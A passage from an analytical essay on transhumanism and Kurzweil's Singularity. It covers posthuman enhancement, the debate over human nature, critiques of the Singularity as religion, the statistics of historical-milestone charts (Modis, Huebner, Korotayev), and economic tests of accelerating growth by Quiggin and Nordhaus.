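- healthspan, the capacity to remain healthy, active and productive in mind and body
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, and also such things as the ability to appreciate music or humour
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people

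A posthuman capacity is one that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human can reach without new technology. One such capacity is enough to make someone posthuman, though Bostrom allows that a posthuman might still count as a kind of human. On this account, a person could be posthuman in health and ordinary in everything else, which fits More's idea that people would enter a posthuman era in stages.

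In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar similarly distinguishes moderate enhancement, which improves important abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. A drug that gave an average student the memory of the best student in the country would be a moderate enhancement, while an implant that let her remember every page she had ever seen would be a radical one.

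Neither philosopher says how much counts as "greatly" or "far beyond." Observers could agree on a threshold in years for healthspan, and they could test memory and some kinds of reasoning, but nobody has a unit for the capacity to enjoy life. The baseline, the present human maximum, also changes over time because it includes the benefits of every technology now in use.

### Five cases

The table applies these ideas to five changes, two of which have not happened. "Typical traits" includes traits whatever their cause, because a test limited to genetic traits would miss most of what people worry about.

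| Change | Power and quality of life | Typical traits | Capacities beyond the existing maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Very large gain | Almost no change | None |
| Writing | Very large gain, after a long delay for most people | Reading alters part of the brain | Record-keeping, judged from before writing existed |
| Contraceptive pill | Large gain, especially for women | Fertility becomes easier to switch off | None |
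| Doubled lifespan | Large gain if the extra years are healthy | Large change | Healthspan |
| Mind uploading | Enormous gain if the person survives | Almost everything bodily changes | Possibly all three |

Antibiotics are the clearest example of a change that gave people more power without changing human nature. Before penicillin, a bacterial infection of the heart valves was almost always fatal. A patient who recovers from one today has gained decades of life, but is still the same kind of creature and will live no longer than the healthiest people already did. Ranking changes only by how much they alter human nature would put antibiotics below a gene edit that let people see an extra colour.

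Writing is a less clear case, because although nobody inherits it, it changes the people who learn it. For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of 63 adults, some of whom had never learned to read. In good readers, an area in the left half of the brain responded more strongly to written words and slightly less to faces than it did in people who couldn't read.

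Writing is also an example of the moving baseline. A Sumerian temple official with a shelf of clay tablets could keep accounts that no unaided memory could hold. By the standards of people who lived before writing, this was far beyond the human maximum. It doesn't look posthuman now because everyone is used to it and because the tablets were outside his body. If a brain implant held the same records, many people would say that its owner's nature had changed. It is hard to see why keeping the records inside the skull should make the change so much bigger.

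The pill works inside the body, suppressing ovulation in healthy women, so it is closer to an enhancement than to a cure. Yet a woman can stop taking it, and it gives her no ability beyond what people already had. The typical number of ovulations in a woman's life had also changed long before the pill. Eaton and colleagues (1994), in *Women's Reproductive Cancers in Evolutionary Context*, estimated that women in hunter-gatherer societies ovulated about 160 times in their lives, compared with about 450 for modern American women, who have fewer pregnancies and breastfeed for less time. If human nature is defined as what is statistically typical of people, that earlier shift would count as a change in it too.

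"Doubling the human lifespan" can mean doubling average life expectancy or doubling how long a person can live. Average life expectancy worldwide has already more than doubled, from about 32 years in 1900 to more than 70, mainly because far fewer people die young. That was one of the greatest improvements in human welfare ever, but it barely affected how long a person can live. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122, still holds the record. A treatment that let most people reach 150 in good health would roughly double average life expectancy again. Unlike the first doubling, it would give people a posthuman capacity, since most would outlive Calment, and it would disrupt every institution that assumes people grow old, from pensions to inheritance.

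Mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and running its patterns on a computer, ought to score highest on both criteria. Faruque reports that in 1999 Kurzweil thought people running as software could become immortal by backing themselves up often enough. But uploading gives a person more power only if that person survives it. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books insists that a file of everything extracted from a brain is not the person. Kurzweil also has doubts. He imagines waking to hear that a perfect copy of him exists and that nobody needs the original. He would object, and he concludes that the copy would not be him.

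He then imagines surgeons replacing his brain a little at a time. He seems to survive each operation, yet the end result is the same as the copy. He admits that this is a dilemma but still thinks of himself as a pattern that persists through time. If he is right, uploading could be the largest gain in power anyone has ever had, but if his critics are right, it kills the person being uploaded. The empowerment criterion can't settle who is right, because it assumes that the same person exists before and after the change. Anyone who wants to measure the gain in power from a change this deep has to decide first what a person is.

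### Does it matter if human nature changes?

A technological change can also alter human nature a great deal while leaving people with less power. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, a government uses biology, conditioning and a pleasant drug to keep its citizens placid. They are healthy and mostly content, but their rulers have stunted their minds and taken away most of their control over their lives.

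Fukuyama takes the novel as a warning. He argues that the gravest threat from biotechnology is that it will alter human nature, perhaps without the victims noticing. In his view, people have equal rights because they share something, which he calls Factor X, that remains when one ignores their wealth, race, talents and other accidental traits. He concludes that Factor X is reason, language and emotion combined in a human whole, not any one of them alone. Someone who improves one part might therefore damage the rest without meaning to. He also doubts that the belief in equal rights would last if wealthy parents could buy their children far greater abilities.

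The philosopher Allen Buchanan disputes almost every step. In *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009), he points out that human nature has bad characteristics as well as good ones, and sees no reason to think that removing some of the bad would always endanger the good. He also argues that people don't need human nature as a guide to what is good, since they already use their idea of the good to criticise human nature. He thinks the phrase "human nature" mostly obscures the debate and that people should discuss the actual benefits and risks. On equality, he argues elsewhere that rights depend simply on being a person. A brilliant person today doesn't have more rights than an average one, so a much more brilliant person need not have more either.

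The dispute affects how to measure a change. If Buchanan is right, altering human nature matters only through its effects on people's lives and institutions, and the human-nature criterion serves as a warning that those effects may be unusually large and hard to foresee. If Fukuyama is right, a change could be immense even if everyone affected by it reported being happier. Buchanan has the stronger argument about what is good, because an inherited tendency to cruelty doesn't become valuable by being typical. But Fukuyama identifies a real difficulty with measuring a change by its results. A technology that alters what people want also alters how they will judge it, so their contentment is poor evidence that they have lost nothing.

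Agar's position lies between the two. He accepts that radical enhancement would add more to people's abilities than moderate enhancement, but argues that it can be worth less to human beings. On his view, the value of an enhancement rises with its size only up to a point, because much of what people value depends on human limits. Someone with rebuilt legs might run a marathon in twenty minutes, but would have trouble caring about it the way an ordinary runner does.

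Kurzweil's more personal appeals rely on goods that Agar would recognise. In *Technology will let us fully realize our humanity*, he asks readers to imagine turning a tune they hum into a symphony with a digital Wagner's help, or being healthy enough to watch their great-grandchildren grow up, and says such technology will let humanity flourish. These prospects appeal because people already love music and their families, but they are little guide to what would be good for a mind that had merged with a million others. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubts that love or courage could exist once the differences between individuals had gone.

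### Is this a religion?

Many critics have noticed that Kurzweil promises an end to death, a transformed body and a universe that becomes conscious. The writer George Gilder called Kurzweil's outlook "a substitute vision" for people who had lost their traditional faith. Faruque thinks transhumanism imitates religious ideas of humanity's final end. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books compares the Singularity to apocalyptic myths in which one event interrupts history, and to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's belief that matter was evolving towards a single self-aware being.

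The reviewer grants that such likenesses don't refute Kurzweil. A forecast of computer prices is right or wrong whatever the forecaster hopes for. The more damaging charge is that Kurzweil gives evolution a goal. Natural selection has no goal in Darwin's theory, but Kurzweil says the purpose of both human life and the universe is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge. He also treats an increase in order as progress, which is a value judgement. The coming merger of people and machines looks like such a large step forward in history partly because Kurzweil has already assumed that history is moving towards greater intelligence.

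Kurzweil replies that he was not looking for a new faith. He began studying trends to time his inventions well, and this work led him to questions about death and purpose that religions had already raised. He says his outlook is based on understanding rather than faith. He argues that traditional religion has devoted much of its effort to explaining why death is a good thing, because until recently nobody could do much about it.

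That answers a charge about his motives, but the same book contains a dialogue in which Bill Gates tells Kurzweil that his optimism is almost a religious faith, and Kurzweil responds that "we need a new religion". It would have no charismatic leader, and would keep respect for consciousness and a belief in the importance of knowledge. Asked whether it has a God, he says, "Not yet, but there will be", once intelligence has filled the universe.

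In his debate with Kurzweil, More said he had met supporters of life extension who neither exercised nor ate well because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians" and warned against belief in a "Future Rapture", a sudden rescue like the one some Christians expect. Kurzweil suggested that people might long for salvation precisely so that they could anticipate the Singularity. More asked who could have given them a longing for that purpose, and Kurzweil answered that it had evolved as a useful trait in a species able to extend its own abilities.

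Kurzweil and More agreed that passivity was a mistake, and Kurzweil could point to his own strict programme of supplements and medication. But More had also said that the danger of passivity was greatest when people think of the Singularity as happening at a specific time, and especially when they see it as the inevitable result of other people's work. Kurzweil gives a date of 2045, and in the same debate he said it was "essentially impossible" to halt the progress that leads there.

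## Do lists of historical milestones show that change is accelerating?

Kurzweil's confidence that nobody can halt progress rests partly on "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in *The Six Epochs* that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. Its points lie close to a straight line, which he reads as evidence that biology and then technology have accelerated steadily for billions of years. But almost any list of great events will produce much the same line if the people who compile it know and care most about recent history.

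### What the chart plots

The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, and time runs from left to right.

Thirteen of the chart's 22 points lead up to modern humans: life; cells with nuclei and multicellular organisms; the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared; reptiles; mammals; primates; the ape superfamily; the family Hominidae; upright walking; the genus *Homo*, together with *Homo erectus* and specialised stone tools; spoken language; *Homo sapiens*; and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. The other nine are art and early cities, agriculture, writing and the wheel, city-states, printing and the experimental method, the Industrial Revolution, the telephone with electricity and radio, the computer, and the personal computer.

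The plotted gaps between great events shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the next event, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points form a steeply falling line, whereas events at a steady rate would form a horizontal one. Kurzweil reads the falling line as acceleration because shorter gaps mean more events per century.

### Fifteen lists and 28 milestones

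Kurzweil may have chosen events that fit his trend. Lanier (2001), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends were a game of connect-the-dots played with an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists together, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points form a thicker band with the same slope. Kurzweil (2006) stressed that the lists' compilers weren't trying to prove or disprove his point, and that most never discussed acceleration.

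He also used the work of Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technological trends. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis pooled 302 dates from thirteen lists and grouped them into 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. These milestones also fall near a straight line.

The lists show that Kurzweil did not invent the pattern, but they are less independent than they look. Two of the fifteen are Modis's own. He says he compiled one of these for the 2002 paper because only Sagan's list covered the twentieth century, and he admits that the other lists influenced it. The *Britannica* list has nothing between the arrival of modern humans and the present, and the museum's list stops at Columbus. The most recent part of the pattern, which matters most for a forecast, therefore depends mainly on Modis's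 judgement.

His method also favours a straight line. He grouped the dates into time intervals that widen logarithmically towards the past, and chose the intervals so that each contained one cluster of events. Milestones picked this way will tend to be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

Sagan's list shows how much a list's format can affect the spacing of its events. He scaled the history of the universe to a single year, so a day on his calendar represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. From the first worms to the first primates and early hominids, his events come roughly 40 million years apart, or one a day. Over the last 4,800 years they come roughly 500 years apart, or one a second. Neither stretch shows any acceleration. The Renaissance follows the Mongol invasions by the same interval as Hammurabi's laws follow the Akkadian Empire. As Modis noticed, Sagan seems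 to have chosen events to fill slots in the calendar.

### How to get a straight line from any list

Suppose that people list fewer events the further back they look, and that the number thins out in proportion to distance from the present. At *T* years ago, they list *k*/*T* events per year, where *k* is a constant. The number of events they list between *T* years ago and some later time *T*′ years ago is then *k* ln(*T*/*T*′). The next event arrives when this number reaches 1, which gives:

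*T*′ = *T* exp(−1/*k*)

The gap *G* between the two events is *T* − *T*′, so:

*G* = *cT*, where *c* = 1 − exp(−1/*k*)

log *G* = log *T* + log *c*

The gap is proportional to the time before the present, so on logarithmic axes it forms a straight line with a slope of exactly one. Changing *c* only moves the line up or down.

Here are five invented dates, each ten times closer to the time of writing than the one before, for a list written in 2000 and another written in 1500.

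| Years before the list was made | Date on the 2000 list | Date on the 1500 list | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,000 BC | 98,500 BC | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 8000 BC | 8500 BC | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | AD 1000 | AD 500 | 900 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1400 | 90 |
| 10 | 1990 | 1490 | 9 |

Each gap is nine-tenths of the time remaining until the list was made, so both lists give the same perfect line. If the pattern continues, the next events on the later list come one year before the list was made, then about five weeks before, then less than four days before. Events on the earlier list crowd together in the same way just before 1500. Infinitely many events would have to fit before the list was made, and none would come after it.

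A 2006 blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, reached the same result by imagining someone who spaces events evenly along a timeline marked in powers of ten. It found that a proportional relationship accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in Modis's gaps. Real acceleration could produce the same pattern, so the straight line is not enough to tell whether change sped up or the list-makers spaced events this way.

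Kurzweil's own endpoints fit the formula closely. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and the next event came two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about 28 years before his book, and the Web came 14 years after the computer. In both cases, the gap between the two events is about half the time from the first event to the book's publication.

On Kurzweil's line, the pace of change doubles each time the distance to the present halves, rather than at fixed intervals as in steady exponential growth. On this line, the pace doubled once between 56 and 28 years before his book. If it had doubled every decade, as he claims elsewhere, it would have risen about sevenfold over those 28 years.

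### Why the Singularity is always near

In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum, who thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines, complained that the chart stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month, which implied that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more general version of this criticism in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have pointed to a singularity that year.

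In *Making AI Inevitable*, a historical critique of long-run predictions about technology, Fisher and Severini (2025) recount how the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal output. In a 1909 essay, Adams supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years would be followed by an electric phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the date would move to 2025.

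Kurzweil told Drum that nobody can validly extend a line into the future on a chart with two logarithmic axes, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present has no room for future dates. Kurzweil (2006), *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and said that the charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. He argued that a forecaster should put time on a linear axis and check that the trend won't run into a limit.

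He is right about the extension, but his reply leaves the "Countdown to Singularity" without an endpoint. The chart of adoption times, which he prefers, depends heavily on its two most recent inventions.

The milestones also provide almost no evidence on whether a singularity would come in 2005 or 2045. If events were converging on 2045, each gap would be proportional to *T* + 40 instead of *T*. For an event 10,000 years ago, the extra 40 years changes the expected gap by less than half a percent, far less than the uncertainty in the event's date. Only events from the last century or so can distinguish 2005 from 2045. If *c* is one half, the gap between the personal computer and the next milestone would be 34 years for convergence on 2045 and 14 years for convergence on 2005, and Kurzweil's last point, read literally, fits 2005 better.

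### Whose events count?

The biologist P. Z. Myers, writing on Freethought Blogs, objected to how Kurzweil chose and defined the events. Kurzweil combines several developments into one point, such as "Printing, experimental method", which hides the short gaps between them. He treats spoken language as a single event, although it probably developed over hundreds of thousands of years. He also uses finer biological categories toward the present, from the class of mammals to a superfamily, a family, a species and finally a subspecies. If the appearance of a species or subspecies about a million years ago counts as a major event, Myers asked, why doesn't the appearance of every species since the Cambrian?

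Some of these complaints matter less than he suggested. The gaps on the chart span about eight powers of ten, so a tenfold error moves a point by only about an eighth of the line's height. Separating printing from the experimental method would make the line rougher but wouldn't bend it much. For the same reason, even serious mistakes can have little effect on the line. For example, the chart places "early cities" before agriculture. The nearest thing to a pre-agricultural city in Kurzweil's source notes, *Countdown to Singularity*, is a Stone Age hut in Israel.

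The changing biological categories are a more serious problem, because they systematically shorten the gaps between milestones closer to the present. Myers pointed out that a historian of cows could trace their ancestry in the same way, with larger groups in the distant past and smaller ones near the present. That chart would also show acceleration, but nobody would take it as evidence of a coming Singularity. He thought Kurzweil's chart measured "the proximity of the familiar". People today distinguish a mobile phone from a corded telephone, but group the bow and arrow with the spear-thrower it replaced.

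Recency bias can't explain all of the apparent acceleration. People made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years, and archaeologists who have studied that period closely haven't found changes to match those of the last thousand years. Myers himself accepted that human culture allows faster change. Such findings are good evidence of acceleration over the very long run, but a list of famous events can't show how strong the acceleration has been or whether it continues.

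### Modis's S-curve

Modis, who supplied Kurzweil's tidiest chart, thinks that the acceleration is over. He wanted to measure complexity, which has no agreed unit, so he defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all his milestones are equally important. If *I* is that shared importance and Δ*T* is the time to the next milestone, the added complexity is:

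Δ*C* = *I*/Δ*T*

Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve, or S-curve, to the results. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about twice as much complexity as the one before. On the S-curve, growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. He preferred the S-curve, which fitted the data with a confidence level of 70 percent, compared with 30 percent for the exponential. On that curve, the fastest change in history came around 1990.

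Neither the exponential nor the S-curve fits badly enough to be ruled out, and the difference between the fits depends on the latest milestones, most of which Modis dated himself. Where he had only one date, he assigned an average margin of error. Two decades later, he had some evidence from outside the original data. The exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis judged in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that none had appeared. The S-curve put the next one around 2033.

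Other people might count the smartphone, or the deep-learning methods behind modern AI, as milestones. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. By that count, AI arrived at least eight years before 2033, the date the S-curve gave. The exponential's forecast was further off. In 2012, Modis calculated that it implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, which had three on his list. One of those three combined the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and few people would say that 2025 brought four changes of that size.

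Modis also argues more generally that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* takes Kurzweil's "knee" as roughly the point where the exponential and the S-curve diverge, and concludes that only about a tenfold increase remains after it. This was badly wrong for computing, since by Kurzweil's figures the computing a dollar buys rose more than ten-thousandfold in the 18 years after the knee. Growth may well have a ceiling, but someone still on the steep part of the curve usually can't tell how high it is.

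Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that the series as a whole keeps rising because a new technology takes over as an old one levels off. He says that he and Modis disagree only about when the levelling off will come. Fisher and Severini observe that the dispute is almost entirely about which curve to fit, and they are as critical of Modis's curves as of Kurzweil's. In 2005 Modis expected Internet use to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 percent. Complexity may be harder to forecast, because a percentage has a natural maximum and nobody knows whether complexity does.

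### Huebner's declining innovation

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used a much longer list than Kurzweil's and reached the opposite conclusion. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) takes 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divides the number in each year by the world's population. The fitted curve peaks in 1873 and then falls. American patents per head of the US population peaked in 1916. Huebner thought technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit and would reach 95 percent in 2038, but he allowed that the human brain might be the real limit, in which case AI could raise it.

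Dividing the number of events by population measures how inventive the average person is, while Kurzweil's claim is about how fast the world changes. Huebner's fitted curve implies a little over 20 important events a year in 1873 and about 40 a year around 1980, because the population grew faster than inventiveness per head declined. By this count, the world was changing nearly twice as fast around 1980 as in 1873, even though the average person contributed less. The count falls after about 1980, but historians have had the least time to judge that period.

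Huebner's events also vary widely in importance. The list includes 37 separate space shuttle missions, each counted the same as any other event. Huebner argued that removing minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper. That may be true, but it also shows how much the result depends on the compilers' tastes. Bailey called the list subjective in *Creative Accounting* (2005). Kurzweil dismissed it as arbitrary in Arthur magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), though that objection applies at least as strongly to the 22 points on his own chart.

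In Huebner's defence, the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that a 2012 study by Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between his index and one based on Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. This agreement is the same kind of support that Kurzweil gets from his fifteen lists, and it has the same weakness, because historians who share a view of what matters will produce similar lists whether or not the view is right.

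The patent figures are less subjective, but changes in patent law affect them, and the more recent figures are evidence against Huebner's argument. He noticed an upswing in the 1990s, and by 2019 the patent office was granting American residents roughly 500 patents a year per million people, well above the 1916 peak.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whom Fisher and Severini cite, provide better evidence for part of his idea. They estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so it takes more and more effort to keep up the same rate of improvement. Progress can still be steady or even speed up if the amount of research grows quickly enough.

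### Later versions of the series

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up another list in the early 2000s, which begins with the origin of life and treats the great turning points as crises of the whole biosphere. His intervals also shrink by a roughly constant factor, and he found that they converge on a date close to his own time. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns in history, reanalysed Panov's series and Modis's milestones. Instead of measuring time back from the present, he let the data choose the date of convergence, using the formula:

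rate of milestones = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*)

Here *t* is the calendar year, *t*\* is the year in which the rate would become infinite, and *C* is a constant. The best fit put *t*\* at 2029 for Modis's milestones and 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev's method doesn't fix *t*\* at the year in which someone made the list, but each date still falls within about thirty years of that year and depends mostly on the last few events. He thinks *t*\* marks a turning point after which change will slow down, not a Singularity.

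A formula of this kind can fit past data closely and still fail to predict later growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a similar formula for world population that matched two thousand years of estimates and gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked within a few years of their paper and has since fallen by more than half. The population on that date was a little over eight billion.

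Korotayev (2024) finds in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* that cosmic evolution slowed down for the first few billion years after the Big Bang, whereas under Kurzweil's law evolution speeds up from the start. Modis's 28 milestones miss most of this slowdown because they jump from the Big Bang to the formation of the Milky Way. A list that included the events of the first second, the first three minutes and the first 400,000 years would have many milestones clustered near the beginning of time.

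### From a count to a size

A count of milestones can measure the speed of change if someone decides what qualifies before looking at the dates and searches every period with equal care. The number of new medicines that regulators approve each year comes close to meeting these conditions, at least while the rules for approval stay the same. This count could show that drug development had sped up, but it would give a cure for a fatal disease the same weight as another heartburn drug.

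Kurzweil's chart also doesn't measure the size of each change, since every event gets one point whatever its effect on the world. Modis's formula converts the gaps between milestones into amounts of complexity, but to use it he had to assume that the milestones were equally important. Under that assumption, a shorter gap before the next milestone means a larger addition of complexity. The personal computer, with a gap of 14 years, would have added about 140 million times as much complexity as the origin of life, with a gap of two billion years.

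The result for a technology also depends on which unrelated events are on the list. The contraceptive pill, for example, isn't on Kurzweil's chart. Adding it at 1960, between the computer and the personal computer, would cut the gap after the computer roughly in half. By Modis's formula, the computer would then have added about twice as much complexity to the world.

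## Does faster computing mean a larger change in people's lives?

In *Singularity review repost* (2012), a reprint of his review of *The Singularity Is Near*, the Australian economist John Quiggin questions whether faster computers lead to a transformed human life. His example is the copy of the book that an American publisher posted to him in 2005. It took six weeks to arrive, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day, even though anyone with an internet connection could by then download shelves of books in minutes for a few cents.

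Outside computing and communications, he saw slow progress or none. The average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, often at lower speeds. A haircut or a restaurant meal took as much work as it had a century before. Writing before mRNA vaccines and the new weight-loss drugs, he thought nothing from recent biotechnology had come close to the medical and social impact of penicillin or the contraceptive pill. The economist William Baumol had pointed out in the 1960s that when progress is this uneven, a growing share of people end up working where productivity hardly rises, because factories need fewer and fewer workers while hairdressers need as many as ever.

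According to Quiggin, believers in the Singularity reply that slow cars won't matter once people can upload their minds and send them at the speed of light, and that nobody will ship goods once machines can assemble them from atoms. This reply assumes that computing will transform people's lives, which is what faster computing was supposed to demonstrate.

### The knife-edge

Quiggin still took the growth of computing power seriously, and he saw two possible outcomes. In the first, computers would do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to economic growth would fade because making a nearly free service cheaper saves hardly any money. In the second, digital methods would take over one industry after another, and each would begin to improve as fast as computers do. This had already happened in communications, where, by his figures, the rate of technical progress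 jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent around 1990.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which people increase the amount they buy when the price falls by 1 percent. Spending is price times quantity. If the price falls at a rate *h* and the elasticity is *ε*, the quantity grows at about *εh*, so:

growth of computing's share of spending ≈ (*ε* − 1) × *h*

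If the price falls by 30 percent a year, the share shrinks by about 3 percent a year with an elasticity of 0.9, stays constant with an elasticity of 1, and grows by about 6 percent a year with an elasticity of 1.2.

Suppose computing starts at 2 percent of all spending, and productivity grows 31 percent a year in computing and 1 percent elsewhere. The table applies the formula to the ratio of computing to other spending, which keeps computing's share below 100 percent.

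| Elasticity | Share after 20 years | Share after 50 years | Share after 100 years | Overall growth after 50 years | Overall growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.1% a year | 1.0% a year |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% a year | 1.6% a year |
| 1.2 | 6.3% | 29% | 89% | 9.7% a year | 28% a year |

Computers improve at the same rapid rate in every row of the table, but the effect on the economy ranges from almost none to output that eventually doubles every three years. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth stays steady only if the elasticity is almost exactly 1. Even when the elasticity is not 1, growth can take decades to move far from a steady rate. After 20 years, it is 1.3 percent in the top row and 2.9 percent in the bottom one, a gap that a recession or a housing boom could hide.

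Quiggin suggested one reason the elasticity might stay close to 1. In weather forecasting, each improvement of the same size in accuracy requires multiplying the amount of computation. If most problems eventually become like this, exponential growth in computing will produce only linear gains in results.

The economist J. W. Mason, commenting on Quiggin's review, argued that the official data would show an elasticity near 1 however buyers behaved. Suppose a million computers sell for $1,000 each this year and another million sell at the same price next year. If government statisticians judge the newer machines to be 10 percent better, they record a fall of about 10 percent in price and a rise of 10 percent in quantity. The measured elasticity is 1, although buyers have bought the same number of computers for the same money.

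Mason found this pattern in the national accounts. Between 2001 and 2011, the dollar value of America's stock of computers rose by 3 percent, while the quality-adjusted quantity rose by 133 percent. Those figures imply an elasticity of about 1.04, just above the threshold for explosive growth. But the value of all business equipment and software rose by 39 percent over the same decade, so computers' share of that total fell by about a quarter. Dollar shares are the safer guide because they don't depend on an estimate of how much better new computers are.

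Even the evidence from shares is mixed. The Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimated similar elasticities from the make-up of American business capital. For 2000 to 2015, he got 0.60 for computers, which is below the threshold of 1, and 1.25 for software, which is above it.

### Did Kurzweil choose convenient trends?

Kurzweil supports the law of accelerating returns with many rising curves for memory chips, processors, hard drives, internet hosts and DNA data. Critics accuse him of picking the technologies that suit him, and they point to many others that they say don't fit the law, such as nuclear power, crop yields, drug discovery, household cleaning devices and the cost of constructing a building. Concorde and the Blackbird spy plane first flew in the 1960s and have retired without faster successors, and the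 speed record for a crewed jet dates from 1976.

Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Satellites took over much of the Blackbird's work, and airlines gave up on Concorde because it lost money, so top speed was no longer the goal. Cars have become much safer, though not much faster. American road deaths fell from almost five per 100 million miles driven in 1970 to a little over one in 2010, which is also an exponential improvement, with a halving time of about 19 years. Computer clock speeds stalled in the early 2000s, but the number of calculations per dollar, which is the quantity Kurzweil emphasises, kept rising.

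Solar power is the best example for Kurzweil's side. The price of panels halved about every ten years from 1980 to 2010 and then fell by roughly 90 percent in a decade. But his own argument relied mainly on the amount of solar power in use, which doubled every two years partly because governments and companies spent more on it. Installation, land and power lines have not become cheaper nearly as fast as panels. After inflation, American households paid about as much for a unit of electricity in 2025 as in 2010.

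The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a broader objection in *The Singularity Is Far*. He agreed with Kurzweil that overcoming disease and death would be good and that no law of physics forbids it. But he wrote that progress in transport and energy had slowed and that millions of people still died for trivial reasons. He thought anyone asking how to end death or build a human-level AI should start with the easier questions that scientists would need to answer first and still couldn't. He added that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one.

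Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", which now looks much too long. Yudkowsky replied at the time that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far off. He said that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. Aaronson's view of transport has proved much more accurate, which suggests that progress in AI and progress in everyday life are separate questions.

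He also doubted that people would understand advanced AIs as little as dogs understand people. Every computer above a low threshold can simulate every other, only more slowly, so a faster mind might make history hard to follow but not incomprehensible. This is true in principle, but a large enough difference in speed makes understanding impossible in practice. For example, a person working through a modern chess program by hand would die long before finding its first move.

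Both sides can always find more examples, so examples alone can't settle whether Kurzweil's trends are typical. Economists weight each trend by how much people spend on the product, so a small improvement in housing counts for more than a thousandfold improvement in something that takes 0.1 percent of a household's budget.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus used this approach to look for an approaching economic singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 percent a year. He first tested whether shoppers were shifting their spending towards the products that improve fastest, which would gradually bring the whole economy up to the pace of those products. He compared changes in price and spending across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Spending had shifted slightly towards products that improved slowly, which cut consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.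 Shoppers did spend a growing share on information technology, but that share was too small to change the overall result.

Nordhaus thought that only production could generate unlimited growth. His model combines a fixed number of workers with "information capital", meaning computers and software. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines as machines become cheaper. If it is below 1, the fixed number of workers limits production and growth slows. If it is above 1, machines do a growing share of the work, including making more machines.

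In one simulation he set this elasticity at 1.25 and let the technology in machines improve by 10 percent a year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital took almost all income, but wages still rose, and by year 80 they were growing by 200 percent a year. The technology improved at a constant rate throughout, so an economic explosion doesn't require the accelerating curves that Kurzweil collects, and those curves don't guarantee one either.

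Nordhaus then tested six signs that such an explosion was on its way.

| Test | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers easily (elasticity above 1) | Businesses outside farming, 1948–2014, and earlier studies | Ambiguous: estimates fall on both sides of 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Output for given labour and capital, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
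| Capital's share of income is rising | National income, 1948–2015 | Positive: up almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Private capital since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Private assets since 1960 | Positive, though the share of computers had recently fallen |
| Productivity is surging in industries that use computers, because statisticians undercount computers' improvement | Detailed industry figures, 1987–2014 | Negative: no broad acceleration |

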